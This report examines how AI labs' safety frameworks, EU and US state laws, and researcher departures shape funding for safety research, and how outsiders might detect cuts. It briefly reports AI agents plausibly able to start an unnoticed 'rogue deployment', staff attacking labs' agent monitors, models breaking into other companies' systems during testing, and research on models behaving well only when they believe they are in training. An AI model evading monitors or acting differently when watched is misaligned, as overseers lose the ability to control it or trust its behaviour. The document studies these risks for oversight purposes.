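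Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic describes the two as broadly similar. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework came out in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of five labs' frameworks. When a model reaches what Google calls a critical capability level, staff have to make a written case that the safeguards are good enough before the company launches it.

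In all three frameworks, the lab promises a result and decides for itself how many people and chips that requires. Depending on who judges the result, five people or five hundred could be enough.

### Clauses about staff and compute

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023, set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do so that tests don't underestimate it. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date, and promised instead to match the effort it would expect from real adversaries.

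In version 2.2, Anthropic also expected ASL-3 security to need "roughly 5-10% of employees" working on security or related tasks. At a company of 4,500 people, about OpenAI's size in July 2026, that would be 225 to 450 people. This is at least nine times as many as the Superalignment team had when it closed.

Neither figure is still in force under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. As in version 2.2, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources." The officer also approves some decisions to develop or release models, which gives them leverage. But "sufficient" means enough to carry out the policy, so a team whose work isn't in the policy can't appeal to the clause.

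Since February 2026 Anthropic has also had to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments and is hard to fund because it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." This is an unusually direct admission from a lab that commercial pressure affects which safety work gets done. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic can change them. It publicly grades its own progress.

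### Required work and the research around it

Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report requires results from dangerous-capability tests, evidence about how the models behave, and an account of the company's filters and security. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to pay for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. These obligations still apply when a new executive takes over a budget.

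Alignment work benefits if it concerns existing models. Anthropic thinks that developers whose AI systems have wide access and some skill at deception should make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mostly on the systems being too weak to do much damage. As the systems improve, it will need evidence about their behavior and inner workings, so demand for that research should grow.

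Safety frameworks and laws don't guarantee resources for research on how to supervise AI far more capable than today's models. Companies can report on this year's models and launch them without it. Anthropic could probably abandon this research and still comply with its own policy.

Required work can also draw people away from the rest. Let B be a safety department's budget before a new rule, M the cost of the work the rule requires, and s the share of that cost that executives cover with new money. What is left for everything else is

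B − (1 − s) × M

With B at 100, M at 40 and s at one half, total safety spending rises from 100 to 120, while the budget for unrequired research falls from 100 to 80. An outsider who saw only the total would think safety research had gained. Unrequired research would lose nothing if executives covered the whole cost, and 40 percent of its budget if they covered none.

The testing required by a safety framework can displace research on how to test well, as happened at Anthropic. The first version of its policy required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic later wrote that this schedule forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the delay had improved the tests. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.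 The company moved to a six-month interval.

An obligation can also create demand for research. In its 2026 goals, Anthropic promised to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, aiming to find things that watching a model's behavior would not reveal. Interpretability researchers could then ask for chips because the company needed their results for its reports. But in *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and retired goals, Anthropic warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new model could take longer than the time available before its release. A team facing such a deadline has a reason to choose methods that work in a few weeks.

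### What Anthropic's 2026 revision removed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The original policy had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding requirements for future models are among the recommendations.

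Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the biology question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, so the rules that Anthropic hoped would bind its rivals had not arrived. Third, the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a policy research institute, which concluded that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

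These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the competitors that have one have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. The first condition will rarely be met because OpenAI and Google are close behind or ahead, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

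A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that Anthropic's earlier policy read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter wrote that if Anthropic had always meant to hold back only when others did, it could have said so.

The change in safety policies matters for budgets mainly because it weakens the case a safety lead can make to an executive. Suppose a lab's head of security needs 50 more engineers to meet the next standard. Under the old kind of policy, the lab can't release its next model if the executive refuses. Under the new kind, the lab may have to admit in a few months that it missed a public goal. An executive who is short of engineers will find the second consequence much easier to accept.

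The revision has not clearly made Anthropic less cautious in a crisis. The company paused some training in the summer of 2026, although neither of the policy's two conditions seems to have required it to. Some later changes made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The reports have also drawn serious outside criticism. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

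The Roadmap's first eight months are a small test of whether public goals can stand in for binding ones.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study of how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on time, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a prototype for extremely secure working conditions | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly finished, with little work on physical security |
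| Way to check that outputs come from the right model | September 30, 2026 | Finished |
| Alignment checks against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished early |

Anthropic mostly did what it said it would do, and the goals probably helped. Only the long-range security project and the alignment goal slipped or shrank. Anthropic postponed the security project in May to use the same resources for a broad upgrade of its existing defenses, which it thought would do more for safety in the near term. That may well have been right, especially given the accidents a few months later. As in the commercial case, though, work with a quick benefit took resources from work with a distant one, even though both projects were about safety.

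After the October update, the Roadmap listed five goals with dates. They cover security, misuse investigations, monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, and two policy proposals. None is an alignment goal, though Anthropic plans to publish more about which alignment goals are worth setting.

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Many of the changes are clarifications, and the policy needs updates to stay useful, but a safety team can't plan a three-year project around a text that changes several times a year.

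### OpenAI's framework after the Preparedness changes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly divided the Preparedness team's duties among other teams, though the company denies this. The promises in OpenAI's framework were made by the company as a whole, so they did not lapse. Its Safety Advisory Group still reviews safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

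The required work seems to have continued. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI restricted work on Astra over its possible hacking skills, which fits the framework's rule that the most dangerous models need safeguards during development. So the framework may have protected the required work even though the people doing it changed managers and lost their leader. That may be enough for a company that wants to release models safely, but it is not enough for a researcher who hoped the framework would protect a particular team and its plans.

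The framework also did not guarantee that the work was done well. It was already in force in July, when OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during testing. Its second version appeared in the same month that the Financial Times reported a cut in safety-testing time from months to days. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not specify how many days are enough. The Decoder describes a move to testing that can keep up with more frequent model updates, which lets a lab meet part of the demand with automated tests instead of more staff.

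### Europe's duty to allocate resources

The European Union has gone furthest toward directly requiring companies to devote resources to safety. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks," meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance some other way, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

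In Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these risks, signatories promise that their management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure lists four kinds:

- human resources
- financial resources
- access to information and knowledge
- computational resources

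The Code covers chips, staff and money but doesn't specify how much of each a lab must provide. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models," and the Code's glossary defines appropriate as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks. A lab could argue that almost any budget meets this standard, and a regulator would need to know a lot about the work to dispute this.

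In a more concrete appendix on testing, signatories promise their evaluation teams adequate staff, engineering support and enough compute to run long tests, run tests in parallel and repeat them. They also promise the teams time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A lab that had cut its testing to a few days would have to explain why.

Under another of the Code's measures, a signatory can show that it has assigned responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also in charge of research or product development. At OpenAI, Mark Chen and Mia Glaese each oversee both research and safety, so neither could fill that role. OpenAI could name someone else or satisfy the measure in another way, but the Code gives it a reason to keep at least one senior safety post separate from research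 and product development.

How much of this reaches alignment research depends on what counts as managing a risk. The Code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory has to examine, alongside weapons, hacking and large-scale manipulation, so it requires labs to resource tests of whether their current models deceive their supervisors. Superalignment would have had a weaker claim to resources under the Code, since it studied systems that didn't exist yet. One of the Code's opening recitals encourages labs to advance the state of the art in safety, but it doesn't specify any amount of money or compute.

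The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. That is roughly twice the annual cost of chips for its safety research at the rate estimated earlier for the second quarter. A fine that size is unlikely any time soon. The Commission's AI Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice."

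The Code may have more effect through what labs have to write down. METR (2025) drafted a model framework based on the Code, with a separate heading for resource allocation. A lab that followed the draft would have to write something there, and staff could later hold their managers to it.

### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and Illinois took its definitions and structure largely from the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template in which large developers write and publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

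California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The state can fine a lab that doesn't follow its own framework, but the lab decides what to promise in it. The lab can also leave trade secrets and security details out of the published version if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it meant to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

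New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027. From January 2028, developers above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this audit requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, says the framework has to cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the lab's own use of its models. Each of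 these will take staff time, but the summary mentions no minimum budget for any of them.

| Rule | Does it require resources? | What else the lab must do | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Yes, in "appropriate" amounts, for signatories | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
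| California SB 53 | No | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Publish a framework and report incidents | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only for the yearly audit | Publish a framework, follow it and pass on audit results | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's safety research would use $1 million of compute in roughly eight hours. A lab that wanted to save money could skip required work and pay several fines without noticing the cost. Executives would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public case and its effect on customers and recruits.

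A law that enforces a lab's own promises also gives the lab a reason to promise less. If Anthropic had kept its estimate that 5 to 10 percent of staff would work on security, an Illinois auditor could one day have checked the number. A promise of "sufficient resources" is much harder to check. There's no evidence that this is why Anthropic dropped its figures, and the 1 percent for elicitation disappeared more than a year before SB 53 took effect. But a lawyer reviewing the next version of any lab's framework would probably advise against putting numbers back.

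Labs can also keep their voluntary commitments separate from their legal obligations. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the legal requirements and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with California's law and the European Code. Its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. This separation gives regulators a document written for them and lets labs be more ambitious elsewhere. It also means a state auditor would probably check the compliance document but not the Roadmap goals, the clause on sufficient resources or most of what these labs have promised about alignment.

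## Researchers who leave and take their work with them

Safety frameworks and laws mostly protect work that a lab needs to release its current models. A researcher whose agenda falls outside that work can stay and hope the lab keeps supporting it, or try to continue it elsewhere. Whether they can continue it depends on what they can take out of the lab and whether the new employer or funder can supply the rest.

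### What leaves and what stays

Researchers who leave take their ideas, their skills and a reputation that helps them raise money and recruit. Colleagues often follow them. The lab keeps its chips, unreleased models, internal data and unpublished results.

Anyone can use a published method, so a lab that restricts publication also limits what its researchers can take with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that people trying to publish on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect." He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

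The production function used earlier gives a rough prediction of what happens when a whole team moves to an organization with 1 percent of its old compute. A team limited mainly by headcount (a = 0.2) would keep about 40 percent of its output, and one limited mainly by compute (a = 0.8) would keep about 2.5 percent. Theory, forecasting and policy research should therefore survive in small nonprofits, while research that trains large models needs another lab or a very rich investor. The formula leaves out access, which matters most for testing unreleased models, because that requires the developer's permission no matter how much money a team has.

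### Anthropic's founders

The biggest departure of this kind produced a rival lab, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues. They included his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy, and Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability. Some staff had worried about OpenAI's direction since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not give them good values.

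The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic continued their earlier work there. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors, three of whom (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike) have since worked at Anthropic, and the company published its own version of RLHF in April 2022. Chris Olah continued his interpretability work, and in May 2024 Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoders to find recognizable features inside one of its own language models.

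Anthropic's founders could not take GPT-3 or the chips that trained it when they left OpenAI. They wanted to study frontier models, which takes a lot of compute, so they had to raise money and build their own. The alignment methods they developed became part of Claude, and sales of Claude now help pay for the research. This is the clearest case of researchers leaving a lab and continuing a safety agenda that needs large amounts of compute. It also added another competitor to the race that had worried some of them.

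### Where the Superalignment researchers went

By August 2024 about half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had gone. Besides the Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, Goldman's article in Fortune names eight people:

- Steven Bills
- Yuri Burda
- Collin Burns
- Jan Hendrik Kirchner
- Todor Markov
- John Schulman
- Jonathan Uesato
- Jeffrey Wu

Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures, which he put down to "people sort of individually giving up."

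Superalignment's December 2023 paper on weak models supervising strong ones had twelve authors. Half of them had left within nine months of its publication: Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Leike, Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship* also lists among those who left. Kokotajlo said some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

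Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI, to lead a new safety team. His plan at OpenAI had been to automate alignment research and run it at scale, which no small nonprofit could have afforded. Much of that plan reappears in Anthropic's later work. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had nine AI agents study how a weak model can supervise a strong one, the same problem as in the 2023 paper.

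Anthropic has also narrowed the plan in places. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, it argues for automating the repair of known alignment failures, such as deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Researchers can measure progress on these with public benchmarks, but the work is slow because they have to propose each fix, run the experiment and check the result. Anthropic contrasts this with scalable oversight, where people may not notice an automated researcher's mistakes. Repairing known failures is a sensible place to start, though it is closer to current products than the work Leike described in 2023.

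Burns also went to Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the government. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said the White House forced him out in his first week because he had worked for Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration.

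### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever took the other route open to researchers limited by compute, which is to raise money. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had run AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion and had no revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). LinkedIn listed 33 people at the company, so it had raised about $210 million per person.

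OpenAI's compute pledge, on its weakest reading, would have cost about $130 million a year at rental prices. SSI's $7 billion would cover that for more than 50 years.

Even so, SSI wanted more chips. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a large stake, which press reports put at $5 billion, and SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Until then SSI had relied mainly on chips from Google, which runs a competing lab, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

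It is hard to say whether SSI is continuing Superalignment's agenda. It says its only goal is a safe superintelligence, but it keeps its research secret, so nobody outside the company and its investors can judge how much of the work concerns safety. Sutskever thinks scaling up today's language models is bringing diminishing returns, and he wants a learning method that generalizes better. Finding one could be a large advance in capability.

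SSI originally planned to release nothing before superintelligence, partly to avoid short-term commercial pressure. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that a first product might be close. A product would not prove that SSI had changed its goals, but serving customers would compete with research for its chips, as it does at other labs.

### A theory group that lasted

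Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that spring as its only employee. It had two researchers when it published *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* about a year later. By July 2022 it had received a little over $260,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. That would have bought very little time on a frontier lab's chips, but it was useful to a group doing mostly mathematics.

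ARC began by asking how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. It now looks for what it calls mechanistic explanations of neural networks. Researchers can measure how often a model solves random math problems by testing it on thousands of them, but they can't work out the success rate by analyzing the model's internal calculations. ARC wants to make such analysis possible because it might reveal that a model behaves well only when it believes it is in training. Researchers could then train against that tendency directly.

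The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also continued its founder's agenda while he was away. Christiano left to work on AI testing for the US government, and one of ARC's researchers wrote on its website that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. Christiano came back as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that a few years of ARC's work might cut a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to 19.6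 percent, and argues that few other projects of that size could do as much.

These are one man's guesses about his own organization, and ARC can't yet fully explain even very small networks. But its agenda, which began with one person and no chips, has lasted more than five years, much as the formula predicts for work limited by headcount. ARC is now hiring someone to automate its research, and the job includes securing access to models and compute. Continuing the agenda may get harder as AI agents take over more of the theory, because a small nonprofit will increasingly depend on what the labs are willing to sell or give it.

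### Work that needs a lab's permission

ARC also had a project that tested models for dangerous abilities, which became a separate nonprofit, METR, at the end of 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on safety targets and scalable oversight at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*.

Money hasn't been the main obstacle. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier labs' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free model use and access to unreleased models. Without that access, its staff would know little more about the models than customers do.

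In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and some nonpublic information about how the companies used them. The main finding of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Arrangements like these give outsiders access to internal models and information that departing researchers have to leave behind, but only for as long as the labs agree.

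Miles Brundage, who was unhappy with OpenAI's limits on what he could publish, also gave up his inside access to the lab after it broke up his AGI Readiness team. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit he launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier labs. He can now write what he likes, but an auditor sees only what a company agrees to show or what the law requires it to show.

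Kokotajlo's work was easier to move because forecasting needs a few knowledgeable people and hardly any chips. He founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. A forecaster who leaves a lab mainly loses access to inside information, which goes out of date within months.

### Research that turns into a product, and research that stops

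Interpretability researchers have also started companies. Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, cofounded Goodfire in 2024 to sell tools for inspecting and changing what happens inside AI models. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. A startup can afford to develop the technique on small models, and paying customers can support the work for years. But customers will mostly pay to fix the models they already use, and research on whether a future model might deceive its developers has no obvious buyer.

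Former Google researchers are planning another venture that would combine people with AI to stop models from going rogue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). The venture is partly a response to the labs' use of AI to oversee AI.

Some researchers leave behind work that the lab continues. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that his was one of several public resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Anthropic has kept publishing safeguards research since then, as one would expect for work that its products need. David Robinson couldn't continue his job of writing OpenAI's safety reports elsewhere, because it required access to OpenAI's tests. When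 he quit, he called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The table gives the outcome for each main case, along with whatever the work needed most.

| Who left | Where the work went | What it needed most | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, Olah and others | Anthropic | Compute | Continued and became part of a product |
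| Christiano | ARC | Staff | Continued |
| Barnes | METR | Access to labs' models | Continued, with the labs' permission |
| Leike | Anthropic | Compute | Continued, partly on more measurable problems |
| Sutskever | SSI | Compute | Secret, with a product possibly near |
| Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Staff | Continued |
| McGrath | Goodfire | Staff and some compute | Became a product |
| Sharma | Stayed at Anthropic | Access and compute | Continued without him |

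This list is misleading because none of these agendas clearly ended. People who start an organization or join a famous one get into the news. When a researcher drops an unfinished project for an ordinary engineering job, the press usually covers neither the move nor the project. Press reports make it easy to follow only a few of the eight people on Fortune's list, such as Burns and Schulman.

### Moves between labs

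Another frontier lab is the obvious destination for researchers whose work is limited by compute, and Anthropic has attracted the most safety researchers from OpenAI. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to Field in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. At about the same time, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

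Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems before Johannes Heidecke, joined Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, according to The Next Web. But in January 2026, Fortune reported, three members of the startup's founding team went back to OpenAI, although the company was valued at $12 billion.

Some people leave for reasons other than protest. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left less than a year into the job, soon after the July 2026 exits of Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. A source told Axios that the wider wave of executive departures was an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Companies tend to say such things about people who have left, but it may be true of some of them.

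### Exit terms and shares

In 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticized the company risked losing their vested shares under its exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, wrote that it barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*). OpenAI then said it would stop taking people's equity.

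Terms like those affect what researchers can take with them more than whether they leave. Someone who can't criticize a former employer can still do theory or build a product, but would struggle to publish an honest account of why an agenda failed there. Ordinary confidentiality duties apply even without such terms, so unpublished negative results stay at the lab, and the next group may repeat the failed experiments.

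Shares also discourage employees from leaving, even without any special clause, because they generally lose their unvested shares if they go. At companies whose value has risen so fast, a year's unvested shares may be worth more than a nonprofit could pay in a decade. Anthropic's stock market listing could make leaving easier, since staff who can sell their shares can afford to take a badly paid research job.

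### Spreading ideas or losing critics

People who think departures do good can point to METR. Its staff developed an early version of the idea that a lab should strengthen its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more dangerous. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. These safety frameworks now shape what labs fund. Rival companies could probably accept the idea more easily from a nonprofit than from one another.

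Some researchers also regain influence over the lab they left. In 2026 Christiano gained a kind of access that few of OpenAI's research staff have. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a nonvoting observer on the company's own board.

Ideas also spread through publication. OpenAI and DeepMind published the RLHF method years before anyone founded a company using it, so other labs could have adopted it even if no one had left. Researchers who leave mainly bring practical skill and a commitment to the method.

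The case that departures strip labs of critics is strongest for OpenAI in 2024. Most of its staff signed a letter supporting Sam Altman in November 2023, and the fullest public copy had 702 names. Gizmodo couldn't find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo or William Saunders, another Superalignment researcher, among them. All four had left by the following May. They may have signed a later version, but it looks as if the people most willing to disagree with the leadership were the ones who left. Kokotajlo warned that the company's idea of a reasonable view is "shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives, so each departure makes the next objection a little harder to raise.

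Researchers who move to another lab are still a loss to the lab they left. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 at the first and 300 at the second would object to a dangerous release. If 50 of the first lab's objectors move to the second, the industry has as many objectors as before, but the first lab has half as many, and it was already more likely to go ahead with the release.

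Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 tests both claims. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he had no safety agenda to take with him. He left the AI industry altogether and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that lab chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it.

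The most damaging comment, though, came from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He also said the risk from current models was low, but State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) found that most headlines left this out. A current head of research can say such things with more authority than a former employee, and he still has a team and chips to work on the problem. But he can do this only at a lab that tolerates criticism, and even there he may change nothing. Executives at OpenAI, for example, read the two employees' warnings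 about weak security and continued testing.

On balance, departures have preserved ideas more than the resources behind them. Leike took the Superalignment plan to Anthropic, but the chips OpenAI had promised for it stayed at OpenAI, where executives could assign them to other work. The plan survived because another lab had its own chips and wanted the research, which is true of very few organizations. If Anthropic lost interest in long-term alignment research, the people whose part of it depends on large amounts of compute would have almost nowhere else to do it.

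## Detecting unannounced cuts from outside

Researchers who leave a lab are often the first to say publicly that it left a safety team short of resources, and they usually say so late. The public heard about Superalignment's chip shortage only in May 2024, after the team had closed. The only direct measurement a lab has published, Anthropic's 6 percent, covers one week. To notice unannounced cuts sooner, outsiders have to infer them from publications, job postings, staff counts, departures, the detail in safety reports and unmet promises. All of these can change when a lab cuts a team, but they also change for other reasons.

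### Publications

Publications show what a lab finished and chose to release, often many months after it paid for the work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a statistical study from January 2026, used publications to test the common belief in the AI safety community that Anthropic devotes more of its research to safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the chance that a publication from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind on a given date was about safety. A program collected titles and dates from the companies' websites, finding 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, read each title and gave probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.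 The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title with a 55 percent chance of being about safety counted as much as one with 99 percent. The author then fitted a curve of connected segments to each company's labels, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

OpenAI's safety share rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Anthropic's fell, which the author called a "very robust downwards trend." The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work from around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. The companies' intervals overlap or nearly do, so the study gives little support for any ranking.

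DeepMind's figure isn't comparable with the other two because it comes from an index of papers, while the others come from company blogs. The index includes DeepMind's work on applications and science, which has little to do with frontier language models and lowers safety's share. A blog contains only what the company wants to publicize. The author thought DeepMind's figure was probably the best guide of the three to how researchers spend their time. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures aren't fully comparable either, since OpenAI seems choosier about what it posts.

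The samples are also small. OpenAI published about six posts a year. If half of them were about safety, a 90 percent interval for the underlying share would run from roughly 16 to 84 percent. With Anthropic's roughly 17 posts a year, it would run from about 30 to 70 percent. The fitted curves also use neighboring years, which narrows the intervals, but they can't reveal a cut to one team.

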